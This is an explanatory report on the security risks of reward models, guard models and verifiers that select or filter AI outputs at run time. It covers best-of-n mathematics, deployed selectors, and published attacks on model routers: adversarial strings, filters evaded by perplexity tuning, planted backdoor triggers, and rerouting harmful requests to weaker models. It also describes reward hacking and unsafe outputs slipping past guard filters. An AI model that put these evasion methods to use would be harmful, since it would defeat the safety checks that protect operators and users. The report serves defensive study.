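# Security risks of using learned reward models to filter and select AI outputs at run time

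## What does a reward model do when it chooses outputs at run time?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward, meant to reflect how much people would like the answer. Its best-known use is in training language models, the systems that write text for chatbots and coding assistants. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. The reward model is used in place of human raters, who are too slow and expensive to judge millions of answers. Practitioners call the whole process reinforcement learning from human feedback.

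The same reward model can also be used after training. An operator can have the language model write several answers to a live request and use the reward model's scores to choose which one the user receives. In this arrangement, the language model is the generator, its answers to one request form the candidate pool, and the reward model together with its decision rule is the selector. A generator that fails on one attempt often succeeds on another, so with a decent selector, an operator can use extra computing power to get better answers without retraining. But every reply then depends on a learned, fallible component, and anyone who can influence its input or observe its choices can try to exploit it.

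### How preferences become scores

Reward-model training usually starts with comparisons because raters find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to give one answer an absolute score. Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, a public explanation of the company's chatbot, describes the standard method, in which people rate responses relative to one another and the reward model learns their preferences from those ratings.

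To get from comparisons to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for ranking things from the results of paired contests. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the formula gives the probability that a rater prefers a:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 1.0. The gap is 1, so the formula puts the chance that a rater prefers A at 73%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, which is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce this penalty, and the adjustment to the score gap is proportional to the prediction error, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. After many thousands of pairs, the scores settle where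 the predicted odds fit the raters' choices about as well as the model allows.

The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, so comparisons alone don't determine what a score of 2.0 means from one prompt to the next. This causes problems for a rule that blocks every answer below a fixed score, though not for a system that only compares answers to the same prompt. The training procedure accounts for truth and safety only as far as the raters cared about them and could judge them.

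### Guard models, judges and verifiers

Other learned components do similar work in live systems, and writers often use the names interchangeably. A guard model is a classifier, trained on labelled examples, that labels a prompt or an output as allowed or disallowed under a safety policy. Its label does not indicate how good an allowed answer is. Anthropic, for instance, released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 with classifiers that check inputs and outputs for material related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

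An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to score or compare answers. It needs no further training, but its marks are coarse. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard judge produced ties in 27% of cases on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents. The paper's method gets a continuous score by averaging all the marks on the scale, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, rather than using only the most likely mark. It then puts pairs of these scores through the Bradley–Terry formula, used here only to compare candidates.

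"Verifier" is the loosest of these terms. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) separates outcome reward models, which score only the final answer, from process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. Labelling each step by hand is laborious, so many developers instead count a step as correct if a language model can still reach the right answer from it within a fixed number of tries. The survey also separates verifiers that return a number from generative ones that write a critique. With agents, which act through software tools over many steps, the verifier often judges the whole trajectory, meaning the messages, the commands and their results.

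In a selector, a guard model can filter outputs, and a judge or a verifier can rank them in place of the reward model.

### Three ways of choosing

The simplest arrangement is a threshold filter, which blocks any output whose score falls on the wrong side of a fixed value. The operator decides whether the user then gets a refusal or a new attempt. If the system keeps sampling until an output passes, the probability of each passing output is divided by the share of outputs that pass. For example, if one output in five passes, each passing output becomes five times as likely.

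In best-of-n selection, the generator writes n candidates independently, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This method needs no fixed cutoff score.

A filter-then-rank system first removes the candidates that a safety model rejects, then returns the remaining one with the highest reward. In the simplest version, the safety score doesn't affect the ranking, so the system can still return a candidate that barely passed the filter if its reward is the highest.

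How strongly does best-of-n reshape what users see? Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability. Take one particular output y to a given prompt. Let F(y) be the chance that a single sample from the generator scores at most as high as y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Assume that no two different outputs have the same score. Then:

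P(the user receives y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

Because the samples are independent, all n candidates score no higher than y with probability F(y)^n. This includes the cases where they all score strictly lower and y is not in the pool, which have probability F⁻(y)^n. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the chance that y is in the pool and has the highest score. Beirami and colleagues illustrate this with a generator that has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The worse output reaches the user only if every sample is the worse one, which happens with probability 1/2^n, or 1/16 with four candidates.

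Real generators have an enormous number of possible outputs, each of them rare, so rank has a very large effect. The figures below apply the formula to an output that the generator writes once in 1,000 samples, when the selector picks from 16 candidates.

| Share of samples that score no higher than the output | Chance that the user receives it | Compared with no selection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in 2,000,000 | about 2,000 times rarer |
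| 83% | about 1 in 1,000 | roughly unchanged |
| 90% | about 1 in 300 | 3.3 times more common |
| 100% | about 1 in 63 | 15.9 times more common |

An error in the score that lifts this output from the middle of the field to the top makes it some 33,000 times more likely to reach the user. Most of that is lost suppression. The gain over the generator's ordinary behaviour is far smaller, and it has a ceiling. Write p for the ordinary probability of y, which equals F(y) − F⁻(y). By the standard factorisation of a difference of powers,

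F^n − F⁻^n = (F − F⁻)(F^(n−1) + F^(n−2)·F⁻ + … + F⁻^(n−1))

The second bracket is a sum of n terms, each at most 1, so the product is at most n·p. Best-of-n can therefore make an output at most n times as likely as it was in a single sample. Beirami and colleagues use a slightly tighter bound, 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is the probability that y appears at least once among the n samples.

That cap also follows from the simpler fact that a selector can only return outputs the generator wrote. This argument does not depend on the scores, so it holds when outputs tie, when the system filters before ranking, and even when an attacker sets every score. It also applies to a whole class of outputs, such as all the answers that leak a certain secret, with p as the total probability of the class. An attacker who can corrupt only the scores can therefore make an output or class of outputs at most n times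 as likely as it already is under the generator.

This is only limited reassurance. An outcome that occurs in 1% of samples can reach the user in up to 15% of requests with 16 candidates, and in almost all requests with 1,000. The probability p also depends on the prompt, so whoever writes the prompt can change p as well as the scores. An attacker may also be able to repeat the request.

Operators accept this because the gain in score is large and most of it comes from the first few candidates. Beirami and colleagues show that, by the reward model's own scores, a best-of-n answer beats a fresh single sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80% with four candidates and 94% with sixteen. People may no longer agree with the scores after heavy selection, because choosing the highest-scoring answer favours answers the reward model overrates as well as answers it rightly scores highly.

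### Selectors in use

By 2022, Google had a system that filtered candidate responses and then ranked them. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas et al., 2022) describes a family of dialogue models in which one network both generates the candidates and rates them. Rating takes little extra compute, because the network has just produced the response and needs to process only a few more tokens (the word fragments in which such models handle text). The system dropped candidates whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, ranked the rest by a weighted sum in which sensibleness counted three times as much as specificity or interestingness, and replied with the top candidate. LaMDA's scorers were trained on crowdworkers' labels of single responses, so they were not Bradley–Terry reward models, though they did the same job. Such labels also suit a threshold better, because each score is a probability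 that can be interpreted without comparing it to other scores.

Google described much the same process for its Gemini app in a public overview last updated in July 2024. The model drafts several versions of a response, each draft undergoes a safety check, and the app ranks the remaining drafts by quality and shows the highest-scoring one or ones. Google does not name the model that does the ranking, so the overview is evidence that the app filters and ranks drafts but only weak evidence that a learned reward model ranks them.

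The clearest early test on real users comes from Chai, an app on which people talk to chatbots in the role of friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained their reward model on user behaviour instead of paid comparisons: whether the user wrote back, whether the user asked for the response again, and how many stars the user gave. In the tests whose settings the paper reports, a generator with 6 billion parameters wrote four candidates and the user got the one with the highest predicted engagement. Live A/B tests compared users of this system with users of the same system without the reward model. The reward model raised average conversation length by up to 70%, and retention, the share of users who came back, by more than 30%. The reward models tested had between 82 million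 and 1.5 billion parameters, so a small reward model can change the behaviour of a much larger generator. The direction of the change depends on what the training labels reward, and Chai's labels rewarded engagement, which is not quite the same as what is good for the user.

Selection by learned scorers is now easiest to observe in coding agents. OpenHands, a company that makes open-source tools for these agents, describes in *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) a small critic model that scores an agent's whole trajectory. The company has built this critic into its developer kit and command-line program. Wang's *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (2025) presented an earlier critic that learned from unit tests. Using it to choose among five attempts raised the OpenHands agent's score from 60.6% to 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real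 software problems.

OpenHands trained its 2026 critic on signals from actual use, such as whether the agent's code survived in the project or whether developers merged it. It measured its critics by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Critics trained only on benchmark data scored 0.45 to 0.48 on real outcomes. Training on code survival raised the score to 0.69, which is useful but far from reliable. On benchmark tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail, the new critic chose a correct attempt out of eight 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for random choice.

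The live product also uses the critic's score to decide whether the agent should retry. When a user turns on refinement, OpenHands by default accepts work with a predicted success score of at least 0.6. If the score is lower, the agent tries to improve its work, up to three times. Each retry builds on the last, so the formula for independent samples does not apply. The company labels the feature experimental but enables the critic automatically for people who use its own model service.

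Research verifiers have improved quickly in 2026. Kwok and colleagues pooled the recorded runs of every system on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard and found that 98.9% of the tasks had at least one successful run, so a perfect selector would score 98.9%. Their own selector reached 86.5%, and they offer it as an extension for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) objects that a score-based selector like this infers correctness from a record without checking anything. It instead uses language-model agents to extract the claims in a candidate's work, run tests or inspect files, and keep the evidence. This method chose correctly on 30 of the 36 tasks that had both passing and failing runs in the pool. The score-based method chose correctly on 24 with the same underlying model, and on about 28 in its strongest published configuration.

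Sun and colleagues also found that 139 of 180 scores from the score-based method lay between 0.45 and 0.55, and that the top two candidates were less than 0.02 apart in 14 of the 36 pools. A selector with margins this small may still choose well on average, but a very small shift in a score would change the winner.

Large laboratories have mostly described selection among parallel attempts as a way to raise benchmark scores. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that its o1 model averaged 74% on a hard school mathematics exam with one sample per problem, and 93% when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 samples. A related system used test cases and a learned scoring function to help choose its submissions in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. It earned 213 points, while choosing at random would have averaged 156.

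Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on a set of difficult science questions when it used a learned scoring model and the computing budget of 256 samples. The company added that this kind of parallel selection was not available in the model it had just deployed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified in ordinary use and 82.0% with several parallel attempts. To get the higher score, it discarded the patches that broke visible tests, then used an "internal scoring model" to choose from the rest. This is filter-then-rank selection with real tests as the filter. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*, a newsletter commentary on an earlier launch, criticized Anthropic for publishing scores from a version that users could not get.

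These statements show that the laboratories have such scorers and that the scorers work on benchmarks, but not whether any given product uses one today. Chai, Gemini and OpenHands are still the firmer evidence for selectors that people outside the laboratories encounter.

### From the training run to live requests

In training, a reward model runs inside the developer's own systems, on prompts the developer chose. Its mistakes gradually pass into the language model's weights, but the developer can test the finished model before anyone else uses it. At run time, the developer has no similar chance to check each output before it is used. The selector judges each live request once, which takes the OpenHands critic about a second, and a single wrong score can send a bad output to a user or discard a good one.

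At run time, people other than the developer also supply the reward model's input. A reward model scores an answer in relation to its prompt, which the user writes. Chai's scorer took the most recent part of the conversation as input, and the user had typed half of it. Google explains that Gemini draws on web search, extensions and uploaded files when it drafts a response, so someone who writes a web page can influence the candidate responses without using the app. The OpenHands critic scores the agent's conversation, tool calls and actions, which can contain text from any file the agent has opened. Users, strangers and even competitors can therefore have some influence on the score, and their aims differ.

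Finally, anyone who sends a request sees which output the selector chose, and can send the request again to see another of its decisions. Most systems reveal no more than that. But OpenHands displays the predicted chance of success beneath the agent's message in its Agent Canvas interface, and users can click to see a list of suspected faults with a probability for each. OpenHands has also posted the critic itself, a 4-billion-parameter model, for anyone to download, so outsiders can score as many texts as they like without sending the company any requests.

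## Who would attack the selector, and what could they gain?

Few selectors are as exposed as the OpenHands critic, and how hard a selector is to attack depends a good deal on what the attacker can see. The usual levels of access are:

- Weights: the attacker has the selector itself, can run it privately as often as they like, and can calculate which small change to a text would raise its score most. Researchers call this white-box access.
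- Scores: the attacker can submit texts and read the number each one gets, so they can try changes and keep the ones that help.
- Decisions only: the attacker sees which output the system returned or blocked, and nothing else.
- A similar public model: the attacker develops the attack on a substitute, called a surrogate, and hopes it also works on the real selector. They need no contact with the target until the attack itself.

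One attack can also improve the attacker's access for the next. Wang and Luan (2026) point out in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* that a copied model helps an attacker recover training data and build adversarial examples, inputs that make a learned model give a wrong score or label. Attacks can also interfere with each other. The survey cites a study in which planting a hidden trigger in a model made later copying less effective.

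### The attackers

| Attacker | What they can change | What they usually see | What they might want |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The prompt, the conversation, uploaded files | The returned output, sometimes a score | A forbidden output, or private training data |
| Third party | A document, web page or tool result that the system reads | Nothing, unless they also use the system | Promotion of their content, or rejection of outputs that favour a rival |
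| Competitor | Prompts, sent in bulk through ordinary accounts | The outputs returned for thousands of requests | A copy of the selector |
| Supplier | Training data or the weights | Their own data, or the whole model if they built it | Victory for chosen outputs, or rejection of good ones |

A user who attacks the selector usually wants to get around the operator's rules, so the operator is the victim. When a third party attacks, the victim is the user. For example, a shop could write its web page so that the selector picks an answer recommending that shop, without the user knowing. This attack is harder because the third party must write the text in advance, without knowing the prompt or the other candidate answers, so it has to work in many different conversations. However, they can often open an account and test the text first.

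A competitor would want to copy the reward model to get the benefit of many human judgements without paying for them. Other attackers might want to learn about the private data the model was trained on. Chai trained its reward model on users' conversations, and someone with access to such a model might try to find out whether a particular conversation was in the training data.

Suppliers have the most power, particularly if they also run the component. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports on a study of 28 paid and 400 free services that pass requests between applications and language models. One paid service and eight free ones inserted malicious code into tool calls, the commands by which an AI agent operates other software. The services themselves were the attackers, and a company that hosts a selector for others would have a similar opportunity.

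### What the selector adds

Attackers could achieve many of these goals without a selector. Users already jailbreak generators, getting them to write things their developers trained them to refuse. Web pages carry hidden instructions for the models that read them, and generators leak pieces of their training data. If an attack would still work when the system returned one of its candidates at random, the risk comes from the generator rather than the selector.

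Corrupting the selector's scores gives limited help to an attacker who wants a rare bad output, because choosing among n candidates can raise that output's probability at most n-fold. The attack can do more damage when bad outputs are fairly common. Suppose that 90% of a generator's answers to some question are good. If an attacker makes the reward model score every bad answer above every good one, the user gets a good answer only when all the candidates are good. With 16 candidates, this happens 0.9^16, or about 19%, of the time. A threshold filter can do even worse, because an attacker who pushes every score below the cutoff leaves the user with no answer.

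The n-fold limit holds only if the selector can do nothing but choose among the candidates. It gives no protection against a dishonest host, who can rewrite the output before passing it on. The limit is also a multiple of the generator's own rate of bad candidates, and an operator who trusts a filter may accept a generator with a higher rate. An attacker who breaks the filter then exposes users to a worse generator than the operator would have released without a filter.

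### Attacks on model routers

Researchers have attacked a close relative of the selector, the model router, in commercial services. A router sends each user query either to a cheap, weak language model or to an expensive, strong one. In the usual design, a learned function scores the query's difficulty, and the router sends the query to the strong model if the score reaches a threshold. The operator sets the threshold to suit the budget.

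Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, treat the router as one kind of control plane, their name for a system that directs work among language models. Control-plane integrity means that hostile queries can't subvert the system's decisions about which model does what. To make this precise, they let the operator state a policy over a run of queries. For example, the policy might allow the strong model to handle at most a fraction ε of them:

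(1/q) · (I₁ + I₂ + … + I_q) ≤ ε

Here q is the number of queries, and I_j is 1 if query j goes to the strong model and 0 if it goes to the weak one. The attacker succeeds by sending queries that break the policy.

An attack can fit this definition even when the answers are good. Suppose an application charges 1 cent a query because its router sends most queries to a cheap model, while the strong model costs 3 cents a query to use directly. A user who gets every query sent to the strong model receives 3 cents' worth of service for 1 cent. A saboteur can do the same to increase the application's costs. An operator could write a similar policy for a selector, such as never returning a candidate that would fail a careful safety review when the pool contains one that would pass.

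Shafran and colleagues attacked four open-source routers trained, much like reward models, on human preferences between answers. One uses the Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers set each router's threshold so that about half the queries would go to the strong model. They then used an automated search to build short nonsense strings for each router, and put the same string in front of every query. Each string took between a few minutes and half an hour to build on a single graphics processor.

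The strings moved 73% to 100% of the weak model's queries to the strong model, depending on the router and the benchmark, and moved none from the strong model to the weak one. Telling the router that a query was complex didn't work. The nonsense text mostly didn't stop the language models from answering the question. On school maths problems, accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67% because more queries reached the strong model.

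The paper classes this as a white-box attack, but the search uses only the router's scores. The search tried 32 new strings per round for an average of 58 rounds, so about 1,900 scores were enough to build a string that worked on most queries. A system that shows users a score for any text they submit may therefore help an attacker nearly as much as one that publishes its weights.

Attackers without the target's scores had more uneven results. When the researchers built a separate string for each query on one router and tried it on another, success ranged from 11% to 100%. They also tested the 40 reusable strings they had built on the open-source routers against three commercial services. On Unify, the strings moved 79% to 91% of the weak model's queries to the strong model and raised the total cost by a factor of 1.7. On NotDiamond, they moved only 15% to 21%, though it already sent most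 ordinary queries to the strong model. On OpenRouter, nine of the 40 strings sent every query to a more expensive model and raised the cost more than eightfold, while the others did nothing, so an attacker who can try a few dozen strings could find one that works.

Attackers can also fool a router with ordinary-sounding text instead of nonsense. In *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025) used opening sentences modelled on queries that score highly on routers they ran themselves. Without any access to the target router, they got 30% to 69% of simple questions sent to the strong model. These figures overstate the effect because they include simple questions that the router would have sent there anyway, but the router's score did rise by 15 to 40 percentage points on average. The researchers also acted as a data supplier and planted a hidden trigger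 in 10% of the simple training queries. The trigger later worked 86% of the time on one trained router and 98% on another.

### From higher bills to harmful answers

A larger bill is a fairly mild harm. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reran the published attacks with two further goals. The first was to make answers worse by sending hard queries to the weak model, and the second was to send harmful requests to whichever model is less likely to refuse them. For the first, they imagine a middleman who intercepts other people's queries and adds the string. That is hard to do, and someone who can rewrite a user's messages in transit has simpler ways to do harm. A user who wants a harmful answer is a more realistic threat.

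Queries were easier to move to the strong model than to the weak one. On maths problems, the score-based attack moved 86% to 99% of the weak model's queries to the strong model, and 10% to 95% of the strong model's queries to the weak one. The researchers attribute this to a strange string's tendency to make any query look harder.

For the safety test, Zhang and colleagues used 250 harmful prompts, most of them already written to defeat refusals. The weak model gave harmful answers to 76% of them and the strong model to about 10%. On the most vulnerable router, the attack raised the system's rate of harmful answers from 43% to 73%. That rate could hardly have gone higher, because a router can only return what one of its models wrote, just as a selector can only return what the generator wrote. On another router, the same method made no real difference. Zhang and colleagues also cite a security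 firm's report that a short, plain phrase got harmful requests past the router in OpenAI's GPT-5.

Some of this risk exists without any attack on the router. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) tested routing between GPT-4o and a much smaller Mistral model on a standard set of harmful requests. Most of the requests went to the smaller model. Sending them there saved money but made harmful answers more likely.

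### Attempts to protect the router

Attackers can adapt nonsense strings to evade a filter that would otherwise catch most of them. One common filter measures perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model, and flags queries where it is too high. In one test by Shafran and colleagues, such a filter caught 97% of the attacked queries and wrongly flagged 3% of the ordinary ones. When they changed the search to also keep the string's perplexity close to that of normal queries, the same filter at the same threshold caught none of the attacked queries.

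That zero comes from one string and one router. Across ten strings per router on the same maths benchmark, the filter's AUC averaged 0.66 to 0.71, so it could still partly distinguish the two kinds of query. On the other two benchmarks, it averaged 0.50 to 0.55, little better than guessing. The disguise lowered the attack's success on multiple-choice questions from 90% to 59% against one router, but success stayed at 98% or above in four of the twelve combinations of router and benchmark.

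Zhang and colleagues found that other ready-made defences did little better. A perplexity filter missed all the attacks written in plain language. One guard model flagged nearly every normal query as an attack, and another performed at about the level of chance. A majority vote among four routers hardly helped, because strings that worked on one router tended to work on the others.

The detector RerouteGuard compares each new query with four known normal ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons indicate an attack. Its developers report detection accuracy above 99% and an average false-positive rate that they put below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. The detector was right on 96% of difficult but honest queries, so it would block about one in 25 of the queries that most need the strong model. The attack strings in the test were new to the detector but came from the same three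 methods as those in its training data, so the 99% figure measures how well it recognises familiar kinds of attack.

A harder test is against an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to fool both it and the router. Such attackers succeeded on 26% to 32% of queries when they had the detector's weights, and on none when they had only its scores. But the score-based search optimised each string without the queries that would follow it, so a better search might succeed.

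### Where the comparison with output selection stops

A router most resembles a threshold filter on outputs. Both compare a single score with a fixed cutoff, so an attacker only has to move that score across the cutoff. In best-of-n, the attacker needs a string in the prompt that favours one kind of answer over the others, because raising every candidate's score equally doesn't change which one is selected.

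An attacker can also write a router's input more easily than a selector's. A router reads the query before any model has answered it, whereas a selector also scores the answer, which the generator writes. An attacker who has found high-scoring text must still get the generator to include it in the answer, and the language models in the router experiments rarely mentioned the nonsense they had received.

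Some routers choose among finished responses, such as FrugalGPT, which sends a query to a series of models in order of price and stops at the first response that a learned scorer accepts. Shafran and colleagues describe this design but attack only routers that read the query alone, so their success rates can't be used to estimate how often attacks would succeed against a system that judges finished responses.

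## How does selection go wrong when nobody is attacking it?

Sampling more candidates can make a system much safer or much more dangerous, depending on how the reward model ranks them. Suppose a generator's answers to some prompt are unsafe 90% of the time, and the reward model always scores safe answers above unsafe ones. With 64 candidates, the user gets an unsafe answer only if all 64 are unsafe, which has a probability of 0.9^64, or about 0.1%.

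Now reverse the ranking. Only a small share ε of the generator's answers are unsafe, but the reward model scores every unsafe answer above every safe one, so the user gets an unsafe answer whenever the pool contains one:

P(the user receives an unsafe answer) = 1 − (1 − ε)^n

If one answer in a hundred is unsafe, the user gets an unsafe answer 47% of the time with 64 candidates and 92% of the time with 256. This is as much damage as an attacker could do by corrupting every score.

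A reward model can be this harmful and still look accurate on average. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) prove this in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, using a generator that has only two outputs and produces the unsafe one with probability ε. The reward model scores the safe output correctly and overrates the unsafe one by a fixed amount ξ. Its root-mean-square error is ξ√ε, which shrinks towards zero as the unsafe output becomes rarer. Yet about (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) candidates are enough for the unsafe output to be selected with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε is 1%, 461 candidates give the unsafe output a 99% chance. If ε is one in 10,000, it takes about 46,000, far more than the systems described so far would sample. The risk therefore depends on how ε compares with 1/n, where n is the number of candidates, so an error that affects one sample in 10,000 hardly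 matters to a system that draws 16.

### Why the highest score is usually an overestimate

Real reward models fall between these two extremes. A score is partly true quality and partly error, and the highest-scoring answer tends to have a lot of both. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

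An overestimate isn't necessarily harmful. If quality and error are unrelated and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then on average half of an answer's lead in score is real and half is error. With 16 candidates, the winner scores about 2.5 points above the average answer and is really about 1.25 points better. The score overstates its lead, but the user still gets a much better answer than a random one.

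The trouble starts when very high scores mostly indicate error. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a formula for this. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at position u in the reward model's ranking, where 0 is the bottom and 1 is the top. The average true quality of the answer that best-of-n returns is:

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

Best-of-n weights each position u in the reward model's ranking by n·u^(n−1). With one candidate, every position gets equal weight, but with 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of the ranking 47% of the time. Developers usually grade reward models by how often they order a pair of answers correctly, averaged over the whole range, so a serious fault in the top 1% barely changes the grade. The fault also has little effect on users until the operator samples around 100 candidates.

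So true quality can fall as n grows only if Q turns downward somewhere. Gui and colleagues work out when this happens, assuming that true quality has an upper limit and that the errors don't depend on it. With normally distributed errors, more candidates always help. If the errors have somewhat fatter tails, meaning that large ones are more common, the benefit levels off. If the tails are very fat, an extreme score almost always comes from an unusually large error and is no evidence of quality, so best-of-n does no better than picking at random.

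Selection can do worse than random choice when the reward model's errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones, even if the errors are normally distributed. In one simulation of this, selection failed even though the reward model had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe the same problem as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring incorrect one. Suppose the scores of correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, those of incorrect answers have μ_w and σ_w, and both are normally distributed. With two candidates, the higher mean decides whether selection helps. With very many, the larger spread wins. If correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect ones have the larger spread, the incorrect answers catch up at roughly:

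n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average. If incorrect answers have a standard deviation that is 0.5 larger, they catch up at about 7 candidates. If it is only 0.25 larger, they catch up at about 3,000. The formula is an approximation and doesn't give the exact best n, but it explains why one operator might never see a problem that another runs into almost immediately.

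### From improvement to decline

Reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when the score keeps rising while true quality falls. According to Khalaf and colleagues, as n grows, true quality can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the decline inevitable, but they prove only that quality has at most one turning point, so steady improvement remains possible.

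Even that is not always true. A reward model could be right about most answers, wrong about the top 1%, and right again about the top 0.001%. Quality would then rise, fall and rise again. Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version, that V(n) has no more turning points than Q.

In practice, accuracy can fall steeply as the number of candidates grows. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used an open reward model to choose among a small Llama model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. The reward scores rose as accuracy fell, so an operator who watched only the scores would have missed the decline.

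Such failures may be uncommon at the pool sizes that live systems use. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt. The top eighth of the ranking was worse than the average answer in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. One reward model did best with two candidates and lost 6 percentage points of correctness by 32. Three others lowered correctness as soon as a second candidate was added, by 8 to 17 points in total. The other 59 combinations showed no such sign of failure, but a pool of 32 can't show what would happen at 512.

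A seemingly minor change to the reward model's input can also make quality decline. When Gui and colleagues gave the Tulu 3 reward model a maths question with each answer, quality showed no clear decline up to 256 candidates. When they gave it only the answers, quality peaked at four candidates and then fell by 6 points. The missing question can't fully explain the drop, because hiding the question while keeping the usual chat format caused no clear decline. They suspect the changed format was partly responsible.

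### When unsafe answers pass the filter

Filter-then-rank does not fully solve the safety part of this problem, because guard models miss some unsafe candidates. Wachi and colleagues define safety hacking as returning an output that passes the learned safety filter but violates the true safety criterion. The name is a little misleading because this can happen without an attacker. The filter lets a few unsafe candidates through, which they call contamination, and the reward model may then rank them highly, which they call amplification.

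How bad the amplification gets depends on the highest scores in each group. Choose any score t. Let a be the chance that a single sample is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let b be the same chance for an unsafe sample. If the pool has no safe candidate of this kind and at least one unsafe one, the system is certain to return an unsafe answer. So the probability of safety hacking is at least:

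(1 − a)^n − (1 − a − b)^n

If t is higher than any safe answer's score, a is zero and this becomes 1 − (1 − b)^n, the backwards-ranking formula with b in place of ε. If the scores of unsafe answers have a heavier upper tail than those of safe answers, the probability approaches 1 as n grows, however few unsafe answers the filter misses.

Wachi and colleagues illustrate this with a toy simulation. Of every 100 sampled answers, the filter passes 39 safe ones and one unsafe one, and correctly rejects the other 60. Safe answers have a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe one 0.2, but the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for the unsafe one. The system returns an unsafe answer 2.3% of the time with one sample, leaving aside cases where nothing passes, and 99.96% of the time with 8,192 samples.

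By a rough calculation, a pool of 8,192 answers contains about 3,200 safe answers and 80 unsafe ones that passed. The best safe answer scores only about 1.5, because the safe answers' scores are tightly bunched, while the best unsafe one scores about 2.6. Selecting the highest score would therefore return an unsafe answer, even though there are 40 times as many safe ones.

In one of the simulation's controls, choosing at random among the candidates that passed kept the unsafe rate near its starting level, so a large pool isn't dangerous in itself. In another, the researchers made the errors equally small in both groups, and the unsafe rate fell to zero by 32 candidates.

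A more realistic test used 714 prompts from three public collections of harmful requests. An open Qwen model wrote 256 responses to each prompt, the guard model Llama Guard 3 filtered them, and one of two open reward models, Beaver or Skywork, ranked the rest. With one candidate, 9.1% of the returned answers were unsafe. With 256 candidates, the rate rose to 13.4% under Beaver and fell to 6.8% under Skywork.

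The paper distinguishes two cases in which an unsafe answer is selected. Either no safe candidate passed the filter, or an unsafe candidate outscored every safe one that did.

| Share of returned answers that were unsafe | One candidate | 256 candidates, Beaver | 256 candidates, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe candidate had passed | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe candidate outscored the safe ones | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
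| Total (parts may not add up because of rounding) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

A larger pool nearly always contains a safe answer that passes, so the first kind of failure becomes rare with either reward model. The models differ on the second kind. Among the answers that passed, Beaver gave its highest scores more often to unsafe ones, while Skywork gave them more often to safe ones. The candidates and the filter's decisions were identical, so an operator who checked only the filter could not tell whether the failure rate would rise or fall. Skywork's good result is also established only up to 256 candidates, because nobody has measured its scores on larger pools.

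The "true" safety labels behind these rates came from another classifier, released with the HarmBench collection of harmful requests. The rates therefore measure how often that classifier flags an answer that Llama Guard has passed, and some of those flags will be wrong. The comparison between Beaver and Skywork is more reliable because both were judged by the same labels, though it could still mislead if Beaver tends to favour harmless answers that the classifier wrongly flags. The rates are also a poor guide to ordinary traffic, because every prompt was a request for something harmful.

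### Choosing the least bad answer

Best-of-n returns a candidate even when all of them are bad. A reward model trained only on comparisons has no score that means "good enough", so the operator can't tell from the scores when this has happened.

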